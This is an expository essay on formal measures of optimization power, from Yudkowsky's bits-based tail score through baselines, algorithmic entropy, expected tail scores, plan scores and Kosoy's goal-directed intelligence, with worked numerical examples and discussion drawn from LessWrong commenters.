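Demski (2023) argues in *Meaning & Agency* that to build a baseline that leaves out the agent, one must already know where the agent is. He starts from Yudkowsky's example of a ride to the airport, with a friend who turns at random as the baseline.

The passenger doesn't believe that baseline, because he expects to arrive on time whichever way the friend turns. If he used his real beliefs, which give a 99 per cent chance of reaching the departure hall, success would score about 0.01 bits. To get a useful score, he has to ignore his belief that the friend is heading for the airport but keep his other beliefs about the streets, the traffic and the car. To do that, he must first draw a boundary around the agent. Demski suspects that an algorithm for doing this would have to contain an "agency detector". If so, we can use the tail score to check a suspected agent, but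 not to find one.

A commenter answered that people do this quite easily. To judge how competent a friend is, the commenter imagines what a typical person would do in the friend's place. Sometimes there is nothing to forget. If a walker climbs a hill expecting forest and finds a grid of suburban houses, the walker's expectations didn't include any builders, so they can serve as the baseline unchanged. Demski agreed that people can make such comparisons, but doubted that a satisfying mathematical version could avoid relying on some other way of detecting agents.

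His objection matters little when the boundary is obvious, as it is for a robot with a plug, but much more when someone is trying to find an unknown optimizer inside a large system.

Altair's toolbox draft sketches a search of this kind. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern called a glider gun keeps producing small travelling patterns called gliders, so we can rank boards by how many gliders they contain. Altair proposes flipping each cell in turn, running the board for 1,000 steps and counting the gliders. If flipping certain cells ruins the result, the optimizer is located in those cells. The search needs probabilities for the boards, but it doesn't require a board with the gun deleted. He hadn't run the test, and he foresaw two difficulties. Flipping cells in an empty area might create a pattern that later destroys the gun,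 even though those cells aren't part of it. Also, some optimizers, such as evolution, are too spread out to have a location.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* instead considers whether a system keeps reaching the same target states from many starting points and after disturbances. Demski accepts that this removes the need for a baseline without the agent. But the approach requires a system whose rules stay stable over time, so it suits the goal of being president better than the goal of becoming president in 2030. It also relies on disturbances that may never happen.

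### Whose surprise?

Garrett Baker, a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected to the use of probabilities at all. His argument, with the steps that other commenters added, runs as follows:

1. The tail score measures how surprising an outcome is under some probabilities.
2. Probabilities describe what an observer knows, not the thing observed.
3. An observer who learns how a process works becomes less surprised by its results, and a fully informed observer isn't surprised at all.
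4. Learning about a process doesn't change it. A programmer who writes an optimization algorithm, and so knows where it will end up, hasn't stopped it from optimizing.
5. So the score isn't a property of the process, and a fully informed observer would find no optimizers anywhere.

*Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* raises the same difficulty with an asteroid collision. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path years ahead, so it is unclear in what sense the collision was improbable. Similarly, a good enough predictor would not have been surprised when Tesla and SpaceX succeeded, yet many people would call Elon Musk a powerful optimizer.

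The commenter who compared a button for the best possible world with a button for a taco raised a related problem, which is that the difficulty of getting an outcome depends on the surroundings. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, even for someone who values the taco equally in both places. A baseline that makes tacos less probable in the desert would give the desert taco more bits, as it should. But the commenter argued that working out the right baseline then amounts to working out what makes some tasks harder than others, which is most of what we were supposed to learn from the measure.

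Altair replied that the measure is how surprised an observer would be assuming that no optimizer is present, whether or not the observer believes this. Someone who knows about the optimizer will expect its results, but this changes only their surprise, not the optimizer's strength. His comparison of the score to length didn't satisfy the critics, because length seems to be a property of the object itself, while the score seems to depend on someone's beliefs about the world.

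A second reply used the example of the tidying robot, which scores 11 bits because the room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. The score doesn't come from doubt about the robot. If the owner becomes more confident that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot, and lowers that chance to 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits. So more knowledge can increase the score as well as reduce it.

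This reply refutes the conclusion that a fully informed observer would find no optimizers, because step 3 is about forecasts of the actual world, while the score uses a forecast of the world without the process. But part of the objection still holds, because in a deterministic world a fully informed observer would also know what the room would have looked like without the robot. If it would have been untidy, success would have a baseline probability of 0 and score infinitely many bits, and if the father would have tidied it, success would score 0 bits. The 2 bits in the example of the ten toys come from grouping evenings when he tidies with evenings when he doesn't. A repeated experiment would give the same figure without relying on anyone's beliefs, but somebody would still have to decide which evenings to include.

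### The shortest description

In the same discussion, Altair suggested a property of the state itself, its Kolmogorov complexity, as a possible replacement for the observer's probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it. A very short program can describe a thousand zeros, whereas a typical record of a thousand coin tosses has no pattern and needs a program about a thousand bits long. An ice cube is simpler in this sense than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what any observer believes. Altair was exploring the idea that a system is objectively being optimized if the complexity of its state is falling, but he was still working on the mathematics.

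Daniel C, who has worked with Aram Ebtekar on the thermodynamics of computation, develops a related quantity called algorithmic entropy. Ordinary entropy requires a probability distribution, so a single state has no entropy until someone chooses a distribution. Daniel finds this odd for a quantity that is supposed to measure a system's capacity to do work, since changing our beliefs about a machine doesn't change what it can do. Algorithmic entropy instead assigns each state a binary string. If all the states have equal weight, the entropy of a state is the Kolmogorov complexity of its string.

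This still requires choosing how to divide the fine physical detail into coarse states, how to encode those states as strings, and which universal computer will run the programs. The chances of the next coarse state must depend only on the present one. Daniel cites an argument that the choice of computer makes little difference for any realistic pair of machines.

The method also still depends on a baseline. Leonid Levin proved that a random program prints a given string with probability roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A state's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore approximately its surprisal on a baseline in which a random program produced the world. The commenter who imagined broken laws of physics had predicted something like this, warning that anyone who tries to do without a baseline will end up with the equivalent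 of one and call it objective.

A simple state also needn't be a good one. "All ten toys in the box" and "all ten toys on the floor" are equally easy to describe, but with equal probabilities the tail score gives 10 bits to the first and 0 to the second. Algorithmic entropy can replace the observer's probabilities, but the measure still needs a ranking of the outcomes.

### Holding the process still

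In a series of LessWrong posts, Bostock looked for a definition that works in a fully deterministic world and needs no "null" action. An early version compared the entropy after one step with what it would be if the connection between a process and its surroundings were scrambled. In Bostock's example, a room is hot, warm or cold, and a thermostat is off, low or high. Three starting situations are equally likely, and the thermostat has the right setting in each. One step later the room is always warm, and the combined state of room and thermostat has 1.6 bits of entropy. If the thermostat's setting is unrelated to the temperature, the entropy after one step is 2.7 bits. The difference, 1.1 bits, is the strength of the optimization.

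That version still needed probabilities for the starting situations, so Bostock replaced them with small changes. The world becomes a network of numbers in which some numbers cause others. To find out how strongly a part A controls a later quantity f against changes in an earlier quantity p, we change p very slightly and calculate the effect on f twice. In one calculation A responds to the change, and in the other A does exactly what it would have done without the change. The measure is

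Op = −log₂ |(change in f when A responds) / (change in f when A is held fixed)|.

If A's response removes seven eighths of the disturbance, the ratio is 1/8 and A scores 3 bits. If A makes the disturbance larger, the score is negative.

Bostock tested this on a simulated thermostat with a target of 25 degrees in a room that starts at 35. At each step, the thermostat corrects 1 per cent of the error it measured one step earlier. If the room starts a thousandth of a degree warmer and the thermostat doesn't respond to the change, the room stays that much warmer for ever. If the thermostat does respond, about 37 per cent of the difference is left after 100 steps, which gives a score of about 1.45 bits. Doubling the strength of the correction roughly doubles the score, and adding a large regular swing in temperature doesn't change it.

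More complicated systems gave stranger results. A more realistic thermostat with limited heating and cooling scored 0 while running at full power, because it couldn't respond more strongly to a slightly larger error. Bostock also tried the Lorenz system, three linked equations known for chaotic behaviour. Some of the scores were negative even with settings that made all three variables converge to 0, and the scores fluctuated wildly with chaotic settings.

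The measure requires a causal model of the world and a choice of p and f, but not an observer's probabilities or a world without the process. Someone must also decide which parts of the network belong to A, so Demski's problem of drawing a boundary remains. Because the measure doesn't rank outcomes, a thermostat that holds a room at an uncomfortable 5 degrees can score as well as one that holds it at 20.

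The measure also counts only how A responds to p. If A doesn't depend on p, the two calculations give the same answer and the score is 0. A rocket without sensors that fires its engines on a fixed schedule would score 0 bits against a gust of wind at launch, even if the schedule was good enough to bring its samples back to Earth.

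## Scoring a gamble

A tail score is assigned to a single outcome. Few processes produce the same outcome every time, so scoring a process usually means scoring a gamble over possible outcomes.

Suppose the tidying robot now has a faulty battery. The baseline is still that every arrangement of the ten toys is equally likely. On half of all evenings the robot puts away all ten toys, which scores 10 bits, and on the other half it leaves them all on the floor, which scores 0.

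### When to take the logarithm

Averaging the two scores gives the robot 5 bits. Another method averages the tail probabilities and then takes the logarithm. The tail probability is 1/1,024 for a full toy box and 1 for an empty one, so the average is just over 1/2 and the robot scores about 1 bit.

The results differ because the methods use different kinds of average. The first method averages logarithms, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the tail probabilities. For two equally likely outcomes, this is the square root of the product of their tail probabilities. Here the product is 1/1,024, and its square root is 1/32, or 5 bits. The second method uses the ordinary mean, which is never smaller than the geometric mean. Since a larger probability means fewer bits, the second method never gives the higher score. The two methods agree only if every outcome the process might produce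 has the same tail probability.

| How the toys end up | Average of the scores (bits) | Score of the average probability (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tidies all ten every evening | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| All ten on nine evenings in ten, otherwise none | 9.00 | 3.31 |
| All ten on one evening in two, otherwise none | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| All ten on one evening in ten, otherwise none | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Toys land at random | 1.08 | 0.77 |

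The right-hand column shows the average tail probability, which is the chance that a random arrangement would be at least as good as whatever the robot achieved that evening. A random arrangement usually has about five toys in the box, so it almost always beats the robot when the battery fails and almost never matches it when the battery works. A robot that works half the time therefore scores barely better than chance on this measure.

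The score would stay there however hard the task was. With a hundred toys instead of ten, the average of the scores would rise to 50 bits, but the failed evenings would still keep the average tail probability from falling below 1/2. Averaging the probabilities first therefore measures mainly how often the process fails.

Averaging the scores has the opposite bias. If a process has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 10,000-bit outcome and otherwise scores 0 bits, its average is 10 bits. A robot that puts away ten toys every evening gets the same score.

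### The expected tail score

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, chose the first method. They score an action by averaging the tail scores of the outcomes it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities given the action:

expected tail score = Σ p_a(x) · tail score(x).

The taxi firm that tosses a coin between Ann and Bob therefore scores 2 bits. Ann always reaches place 8, which scores 3 bits, and Bob always reaches place 5, which scores 1 bit, so the average is 2. Averaging their tail probabilities first and then converting the result to bits would give 1.68 bits.

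The expected tail score is linear under mixing for any odds and any pair of gambles. This is because the baseline and the ordering fix each outcome's score in advance, and the process determines only the probabilities that weight those scores. MacDermott and Oldenziel later made linearity one of their formal requirements for a measure.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* reached the same formula while working on a different problem, how to separate luck from ability. The commenter imagined a simplified Rubik's cube with eight states. Six are equally bad, the seventh is better, and the eighth is solved. If all eight are equally likely without a solver, the six bad states score 0 bits, the seventh scores 2 and the eighth scores 3.

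One mechanical solver always solves the puzzle, scoring 3 bits each time. A second solver sometimes solves it and sometimes stops at the seventh state, and nobody knows how often it does each. If it stops at the seventh state on its first two attempts and solves the puzzle on its third, it scores 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2.33.

That figure describes three attempts, and the solver may be much better than they suggest. A machine that solves the puzzle nine times in ten has an expected tail score of 2.9 bits, yet nearly 3 per cent of the time it will fail at least twice in its first three attempts. The commenter proposed replacing the observed results with the solver's long-run probabilities, which gives the expected tail score. Those probabilities must still be estimated. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the estimated chance of a solution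 after the three attempts is 2/5 and the estimated score is 2.4 bits.

The commenter also wanted an average because adding up the scores of separate attempts would give the perfect solver 3 bits after one puzzle and 6 after two, even though the machine hasn't changed. The commenter suggested calling the score on a given occasion "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the expected score.

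The distinction also applies to people. Suppose somebody's life has moved the world by a trillion bits, and we could rerun history many times from that person's birth, changing details that seem irrelevant. If the average across those reruns were only a million bits, the trillion would be mostly luck.

This example also shows that to calculate the expected tail score, the observer needs the probabilities of the process's results when it is at work, as well as an ordering and a baseline. Because a life happens only once, unlike a puzzle solver's repeatable task, someone has to decide which details may vary in imaginary reruns and which must stay the same. This is like deciding which evenings to include when estimating how often the father tidies up.

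Even when repetition is possible, a reliable estimate can take a long time. The robot with the faulty battery scores 10 or 0 bits each evening, and an average over 100 evenings will typically be off by about half a bit. The process with a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 bits is much harder to measure. About nine times out of ten, a hundred runs will include no success, and the estimate will be 0 bits instead of 10.

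### A coin flip that beats a better plan

In August 2023, MacDermott and Oldenziel published a small counterexample to their own proposal. It has three outcomes, equally likely in the baseline, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action produces the middle outcome for certain. The other produces the worst or the best outcome with equal probability.

The certain outcome has an expected utility of 3 and the coin flip has 2, so an agent with these utilities would choose the certain outcome. The expected tail scores are the other way round:

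| Action | Expected utility | Expected tail score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | log₂(3/2) = 0.585 |
| Even odds of worst and best | 2 | ½ · 0 + ½ · log₂ 3 = 0.792 |

Expected utility and expected tail score disagree over a wide range of odds. A gamble between the worst and best outcomes matches the middle outcome in expected utility when the best outcome has a 75 per cent chance, but matches it in expected tail score when that chance is only 37 per cent. Between those two figures, the gamble has the higher score even though it is worse for the agent.

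The cause is that utility and tail score space the outcomes differently. The middle outcome is three quarters of the way from worst to best in utility, but only a little over a third of the way in tail score, because the steps in tail score get bigger towards the top. The ride to the airport has the same problem. If the passenger's utilities are the place numbers, place 5 for certain is a better choice than even odds of place 8 and place 1, but it scores only 1 bit while the gamble scores 1.5 bits.

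Averaging the tail probabilities before taking the logarithm has the same problem. In the three-outcome example, the coin flip's average tail probability is 2/3, the same as the middle outcome's, so the two actions tie at 0.585 bits even though the agent isn't indifferent between them. The second method replaces the first method's spacing of outcomes with another, in which equally likely outcomes are equal distances apart.

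A different baseline can remove the disagreement. Suppose the worst outcome has a baseline probability of 14/16 and the other two have 1/16 each. The tail probabilities from worst to best are then 1, 1/8 and 1/16, so the tail scores are 0, 3 and 4 bits, which equal the utilities. Someone who knew the utilities could always construct such a baseline, but the probabilities of a real baseline need not match what an agent cares about.

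### Is an ordering enough?

Altair's comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* give a reason to think the counterexample isn't a fault in the measure. He separates optimization from agency and regards this as one of the real divisions in the subject. He takes optimization to be a system's state moving up an ordering. Agents also have utility functions, because they have to choose between actions whose results are uncertain.

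He illustrates this with five states in the order A < B < C < D < E and an agent that starts in C. One action gives a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D. The other gives a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. As on the ride to the airport, the ordering doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the five states are equal distances apart, the two actions have the same expected utility, so changing the spacing can tip the choice either way.

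Altair contrasts this agent with gradient descent, which adjusts a program's numerical settings step by step in whichever direction reduces its error and never compares two gambles. Natural selection doesn't compare gambles either. Mutations appear at random, and some of their carriers die. Altair had worked only with deterministic systems, which follow a single path from a given starting state, and had never needed to attach weights to an ordering to understand what optimization is. He didn't rule out that someone could describe these processes mathematically as maximizing expected utility.

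Other participants in the discussion doubted that the border lies there. One pointed out that even an agent doesn't have to rank the two gambles, because it only needs to act and could pick one at random. Another thought weights might make sense for a process that is clearly not an agent. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could serve as something like a utility function. The same commenter acknowledged that it becomes circular to derive a utility function from a system's usual behaviour and then use it to measure how well the system optimizes.

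Altair's argument shows that a process can move up an ordering without having a utility function. It also makes the counterexample less damaging, as Oldenziel acknowledged, because a measure of movement up an ordering was never meant to reflect how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. But the argument is about what happens inside the process. To judge which of two unreliable robots optimizes more strongly, an observer has to compare two gambles, even if neither robot can make that comparison itself.

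Suppose one agent reaches the best state with probability 0.5 and the third best with probability 0.5, while another reaches the second best with probability 0.99 and the fourth best with probability 0.01. In 2024 work for the research programme AI Safety Camp, Bagiński argues that ranking the states is not enough to determine which agent is the stronger optimizer, because the comparison requires numerical values for the states.

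The claim is correct for this pair, because the first agent is more likely to reach the best state and the second is more likely to reach at least the second best. But the ordering is enough to compare some other gambles. If a better battery lets a robot tidy the whole room on three evenings out of four, that robot is better than one that succeeds on one evening out of two, however much each toy matters. More generally, if one gamble gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of the ordering, it has at least as high an expected utility for any utility function that fits the ordering. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance, and the expected tail score is always consistent with it.

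Another way to avoid numbers is to compare gambles by a chosen percentile. Bagiński discusses this for the sequence of states a system passes through over time, where an ordering lets an observer pick out the worst, best or median state, but not calculate an average. The same method works for the possible results of a gamble. The first agent is ahead if the observer compares best possible results, but the second is ahead at the 25th percentile, where it gets the second-best state and the first agent gets the third best. High percentiles favour an agent that occasionally reaches the top, while low ones favour an agent that avoids bad results. The observer still has to choose the percentile, because the ordering doesn't determine it, and the comparison ignores the rest of the distribution.

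Tail scores do allow a comparison. If all the states are equally likely in the baseline, the first agent's expected tail score is about 0.22 bits higher than the second's, whatever the number of states. With a different baseline, the second agent can score higher. If the best state has a baseline probability of 20 per cent, the second best 1 per cent and the third best 30 per cent, the first agent's expected score is about 1.6 bits and the second's is about 2.2.

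Bagiński's main conclusion is that converting an ordering into bits turns it into a value function. Once each state has a number of bits, the strongest optimizer has the highest expected total over some period or, in Altair's counterfactual version, the highest expected number at a chosen moment. Both are ordinary problems of maximizing expected value. Since almost every interesting environment is uncertain, Bagiński doubts that the purely ordinal idea has much use.

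The first step of this argument is sound. If a score is linear under mixing, it ranks gambles by the average of numbers attached to their outcomes, as a utility function does. Anyone who uses the expected tail score has therefore chosen a utility function, even if unintentionally. That function depends on the baseline and reflects how rare the outcomes are, so it isn't the agent's own, as the three-outcome example shows. The argument doesn't affect Altair's deterministic cases, in which a run has one final state and an observer can compare two final states by the ordering alone.

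### Ranking whole plans

If the utilities are available, an obvious remedy is to average them before measuring rarity. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed measuring how unlikely the baseline is to produce a utility at least as high as the process's expected utility. For example, if baseline utilities are normally distributed and the process raises expected utility by one standard deviation, the baseline has about a 16 per cent chance of doing as well, which is about 2.7 bits.

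Another commenter replied that this was the tail score again and used only the ordering of outcomes, and the proposer agreed. That is true for a guaranteed outcome but not for a gamble, because expected utility depends on how far apart the utilities are. If the value of an evening is the number of toys in the box, the robot with the faulty battery has an expected value of 5. A random arrangement does at least that well 62 per cent of the time, so the robot gets 0.68 bits. If only a completely tidy room has any value, the robot's expected value is half that of a tidy room, and only a full box reaches that level. The robot then gets 10 bits, as would a robot that succeeded on one evening in a hundred.

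That last result arises from comparing an average with single outcomes. The sixth remark in *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests comparing like with like. If an observer knows the probabilities of an action's consequences, or has measured them repeatedly, and knows a utility function as well as an ordering, the observer can ask how improbably high the expected utility of a whole plan is among all possible plans. The plans can themselves be gambles. The definition is

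plan score(a) = −log₂(weight of the plans with expected utility at least as high as a's),

where the weights of all the plans add up to 1.

Suppose eight equally likely plans have expected utilities equal to the integers from 0 to 7. The best plan scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits because no other plan is as good. The worst scores 0 bits because all eight are at least as good. A coin flip between these two plans has an expected utility of 3.5. Four of the eight plans, those with utilities 4 to 7, do at least that well, so the coin flip scores log₂(8/4) = 1 bit, while the average of the two plans' scores is 1.5 bits.

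Plan scores are not linear under mixing, because utilities are averaged before the ranking and the logarithm. In return, a plan can never score higher than one with a greater expected utility, though the two can tie. In the three-outcome example, if the only plans are the three that guarantee one outcome each, the certain middle outcome and the coin flip both score 0.585 bits, because no plan's expected utility falls between theirs.

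A larger set of plans breaks the tie. Suppose every mixture of the three outcomes counts as a plan, weighted uniformly over the possible combinations of probabilities. A quarter of the plans are then at least as good as the middle outcome, and two thirds are at least as good as the coin flip. The middle outcome now scores 2 bits, while the coin flip still scores 0.585. Getting the best outcome for certain would score infinitely many bits, because a random mixture has zero probability of matching it. The agent and its utilities have not changed, so a plan score has no definite meaning until someone chooses the weights on plans.

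Plan scores also separate ability from luck better than single results do. A driver who takes the most reliable route and meets an accident has still chosen a good plan. Yudkowsky requires the person judging the plan to be better informed than the planner. If the planner's own beliefs supplied the probabilities, someone certain that a worthless lottery ticket would win could get a very high score for buying it.

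### The best few plans as a yardstick

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote out the plan-level formula in his December 2020 essay *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing*, then proposed a version he thought was more intuitive. This version uses a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the best fraction q of the available actions (the best tenth if q = 0.1). The score of a complete AI model, which may behave randomly, is −log₂ q, where q is the fraction at which a quantilizer would do as well as the model.

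The essay asks for the smallest such fraction. A smaller fraction never does worse, though, so the definition works only if it uses the largest fraction at which the quantilizer is still at least as good as the model. On that reading, the eight plans get these scores:

| Expected utility | Plan score (bits) | Quantilizer score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.68 |
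| 4 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 3.5 (coin flip between best and worst) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A plan with an expected utility of 6 gets fewer bits from the quantilizer version because picking at random from the best three of the eight plans also averages 6, and choosing from the top three eighths counts as 1.42 bits. The difference matters most in the fifth row. Choosing one of the eight plans at random has an expected utility of 3.5, the same as the coin flip, so it gets 1 bit as a plan score even though it involves no selection. The quantilizer version gives it 0. It also gives 0 to everything worse than random choice, so it doesn't distinguish a clumsy process from a harmful one.

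Hubinger describes a quantilizer as roughly equivalent to drawing 1/q random actions and keeping the best. This helps interpret the bits, since 3 bits corresponds roughly to the best of eight tries. But eight random draws from the eight plans sometimes miss the top plan, so the best draw averages about 6.5.

Hubinger wanted the measure to check whether a method of training AI systems is equally good at producing systems for different goals. He worried that a company might have an AI that follows instructions but is much better at making money than at anything harder to measure, so that its owners' other values gradually lose out. Comparing raw utilities wouldn't reveal this, because some goals are harder to satisfy and utilities for different goals have no common unit. A rank among possible actions can be compared across goals, and Hubinger's test is that these scores should vary little from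 one goal to another.

For the weights, he suggested a universal prior, which favours actions that a short computer program can specify. A commenter pointed out that even a strategy trillions of pages long could count as simple under this prior. If someone in a very simple universe wrote the strategy down in a prominent place, a short program could specify it by pointing to that place, and carrying it out would earn few bits.

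### How complicated a rival would have to be

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked a different question, whether an observer can tell from a system's behaviour alone if it is pursuing a goal, and developed a related measure called goal-directed intelligence to answer it. The behaviour is given as a policy, a rule that determines what the system does after each possible history of actions and observations.

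Every policy is the best possible one for some utility function and some set of beliefs about the environment, so this property cannot distinguish goal-directed policies from others. For any behaviour, an observer can invent a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, or beliefs according to which doing anything else leads to disaster.

Kosoy rules out such inventions by charging for their complexity. In the version without limits on computing power, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ with an expected utility at least as high as π's satisfies

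K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀||ζ) + g.

K is Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length. The middle term on the right is the KL divergence of ζ from ζ₀, a standard set of beliefs that gives more weight to simpler environments. This term penalizes assuming an unusual environment. So g is how much more complex the simplest equally successful policy is than the goal and the beliefs together.

Suppose the goal takes 100 bits to describe, the penalty for the beliefs is 50 bits, and no policy shorter than 400 bits does as well. Then g can be as high as 250. If the observer instead explains the same behaviour by a goal of doing exactly what the policy does, that goal takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself, and nothing remains for g. A critic objected that any policy can be rewritten in this way with a small addition to its program. Kosoy agreed but replied that the rewriting scores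 near zero, so her definition uses a simpler goal whenever one scores higher.

The definition seems to have a loophole that would keep g from ever being large. A short program could contain the goal, the beliefs and an instruction to find the best policy for them, and it would be hardly longer than the goal and the beliefs alone. Kosoy first solved this by adding a penalty for computing time and memory, both when running the policy and when working it out beforehand. Searching through every possible policy takes an enormous amount of time, so the short program receives a large penalty. She later realized that the definition can also work without the penalty. Her standard beliefs combine every environment that a program could simulate, and no program can calculate that combination exactly, so the short program may be impossible to run.

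With the utility function and beliefs held fixed, this is nearly the same as a plan score. Each policy gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. The policies that do at least as well as π then have a combined weight of roughly 2 to the power of minus the complexity of the simplest one, because the simplest contributes most of that weight. In the example, that complexity is 400 bits, and subtracting 150 for the goal and beliefs gives Kosoy's 250. She noted the connection in a comment on *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing*, and recommended that Hubinger make a similar correction for the complexity of the goal. Without the correction, an algorithm that serves every goal equally well, but has to contain a description of the goal it serves, would get a score that varies with the length of that description. A later proposal of hers for identifying the person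 an AI should assist uses a plan-level measure more directly, rating a program by how few policies would do better by its own utility function.

Kosoy's definition treats a gamble the same way plan scores do. It first combines the policy's uncertain results into one expected utility and then compares that with rival policies, so a coin flip between two policies doesn't generally get the average of their scores. An observer has less to choose by hand, because complexity provides the weights and the observer can search for the utility function and beliefs that give the highest g. But Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of computer, so a difference of a few bits between two policies may mean nothing, though a very large g stays large for any reasonable choice.

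MacDermott's later paper with several colleagues, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), also starts from a utility function. It models a system as a network of causes, marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities, and measures how accurately one can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it is pursuing those utilities. A system that pursues a goal predictably can do well on this measure even if it has little power to affect the result. It gets a high plan score only if few of the available plans would have served the goal as well as the one it chose.

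## Counting how much better an outcome is

Plan scores use a utility function to rank gambles, but a plan gets the same score whether it is much better than the next-best plan or barely better. The tail score also ignores the size of the gain.

Armstrong objected to this in *How to measure optimisation power*, using the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human solution but only slightly better. He didn't think anyone needed to fear such an AI. He suggested measuring how far an AI moves the world from the status quo instead, although an AI that changes the world a lot may have failed badly.

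Some readers replied that Armstrong had described a fact about the problem, not a fault in the measure. If one solution is vastly rarer than another but barely better, there is little left to gain. One reader imagined a problem in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The problem determines how value rises with rarity, though it may be that nobody knows the relationship before solving the problem.

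The reply is right about what the bits measure, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's practical point. Someone deciding whether to fear an AI cares about what it can bring about, and they can infer this from a number of bits only if they already know how the value of outcomes rises with their rarity. Bits can also make a large gain look small. If half of all candidate drugs cured a disease and the rest did nothing, finding a cure would score 1 bit.

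An ordering can't represent one outcome being "a tiny bit better" than another. Another reader compared an investor who wants as many dollars as possible with one who wants to maximize the logarithm of dollars. Both rank guaranteed sums in the same order, so a given fortune gets the same tail score from either ranking. But going from 1 million dollars to 2 million adds a million units of utility for the first investor and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 unit for the second, the same as going from 1 dollar to 2.

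Altair worried about the same loss of information in 2012. Suppose two processes reach outcomes with the same utility, and each had a 1 per cent baseline chance of doing at least this well. Both score 6.6 bits. If the outcomes better than the one reached were only slightly better for the first process but enormously better for the second, the first seems more impressive, because the second missed a much larger gain. But if the second process also avoided far worse outcomes than the first faced, it seems to deserve extra credit.

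Given only an ordering of outcomes, the quickest way to score how much better one is than another is to number the ranks and treat the numbers as values. Bagiński, in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, regards this as an unjustified hack, like assigning equal probabilities to possibilities one knows nothing about. Measuring the differences requires a utility function, but its unit and zero are arbitrary, so the score must not depend on them.

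### Growth in proportion

Altair's 2012 proposal measures power at a single moment, using the rate at which a process raises expected utility (EU). He wanted the score to be positive when EU is rising and negative when it is falling, even if EU itself is below zero. He also wanted constant positive power to make EU grow exponentially. He thought this natural because optimization processes can improve themselves and so get increasing returns.

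The rate of change alone has the right sign, but a constant rate produces growth in a straight line. Dividing the rate by EU gives proportional growth, like an interest rate, and a constant interest rate does produce exponential growth. But when EU is negative and falling, the two minus signs cancel, so a process gets a positive score for making things worse. Altair therefore tentatively divided by the absolute value:

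power = (dEU/dt) / |EU|.

He wasn't happy with this formula because the absolute value seemed arbitrary and the score becomes infinite as EU passes through zero. The formula also satisfies the second wish only when EU is positive. If EU starts at −100 and power stays at 0.1 per minute, EU after t minutes is −100·e^(−0.1t), which rises more and more slowly and never reaches 0.

A worse fault appears when someone adds a constant to every utility. Suppose the tidying robot puts away ten toys, one per minute. One observer uses the number of toys in the box as the utility, and another uses minus the number of toys on the floor, which is always 10 lower. The two utilities represent the same preferences.

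| Minutes since the start | EU, toys in the box | Power per minute | EU, minus toys on the floor | Power per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −9 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | −5 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.11 | −1 | 1.00 |

On the first scale, the robot's power starts out infinite and steadily falls, while on the second it starts low and grows without limit as the robot finishes the job.

Altair suspected that utility might have a natural zero, because nobody would say that stubbing a toe is worth 1,000,000 units and getting a car is worth 1,002,000. A commenter answered that people who call a stubbed toe bad are comparing it with not stubbing the toe, and that this difference doesn't fix a zero for the whole scale. The commenter saw more merit in Altair's idea of putting zero at the expected utility of a world without the agent. Adding a constant to every utility then doesn't change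 the score. But a process that has just begun hasn't changed anything yet, so its expected utility is zero and its first improvement scores infinitely high, however small it is.

The same commenter didn't share the second wish, and thought exponential growth in utility ought to require growing power. In that case, the plain rate of change in utility would suffice. Adding a constant to utility doesn't change that rate, but doubling the utility scale doubles it.

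*What is optimization power, formally?* called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive. A commenter on that post suggested using regret, which compares a strategy's payoff with that of the best possible strategy, as a difference or a ratio. Both versions depend on the scale of the utilities. If the utilities on the ride to the airport are the place numbers, a driver who reaches place 7 is 1 unit short of the best result and gets 87.5 per cent of it. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 50 puts the same driver 10 units short, with 92 per cent of the best result.

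### Dividing by the spread

Commenters on Altair's 2012 post found a better divisor. One of them wanted to compare the expected utility of what an agent does with the average over everything it could have done. Another suggested dividing the difference by that average, noticed that this makes no sense if the average is zero or negative, and proposed the standard deviation instead. This is a measure of how widely the options' expected utilities spread around their average:

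score = (EU achieved − average EU of the options) / standard deviation of the options' EUs.

The score is an outcome's utility minus the average utility, divided by the standard deviation, so it stays the same if every utility is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount. Suppose a driver has eight options, each leading to a different place, and the places are numbered 1 to 8. If each place's utility is its number, the average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 2.29, so reaching place 8 scores 1.53. Multiplying the utilities by 10 and adding 50 gives the same score.

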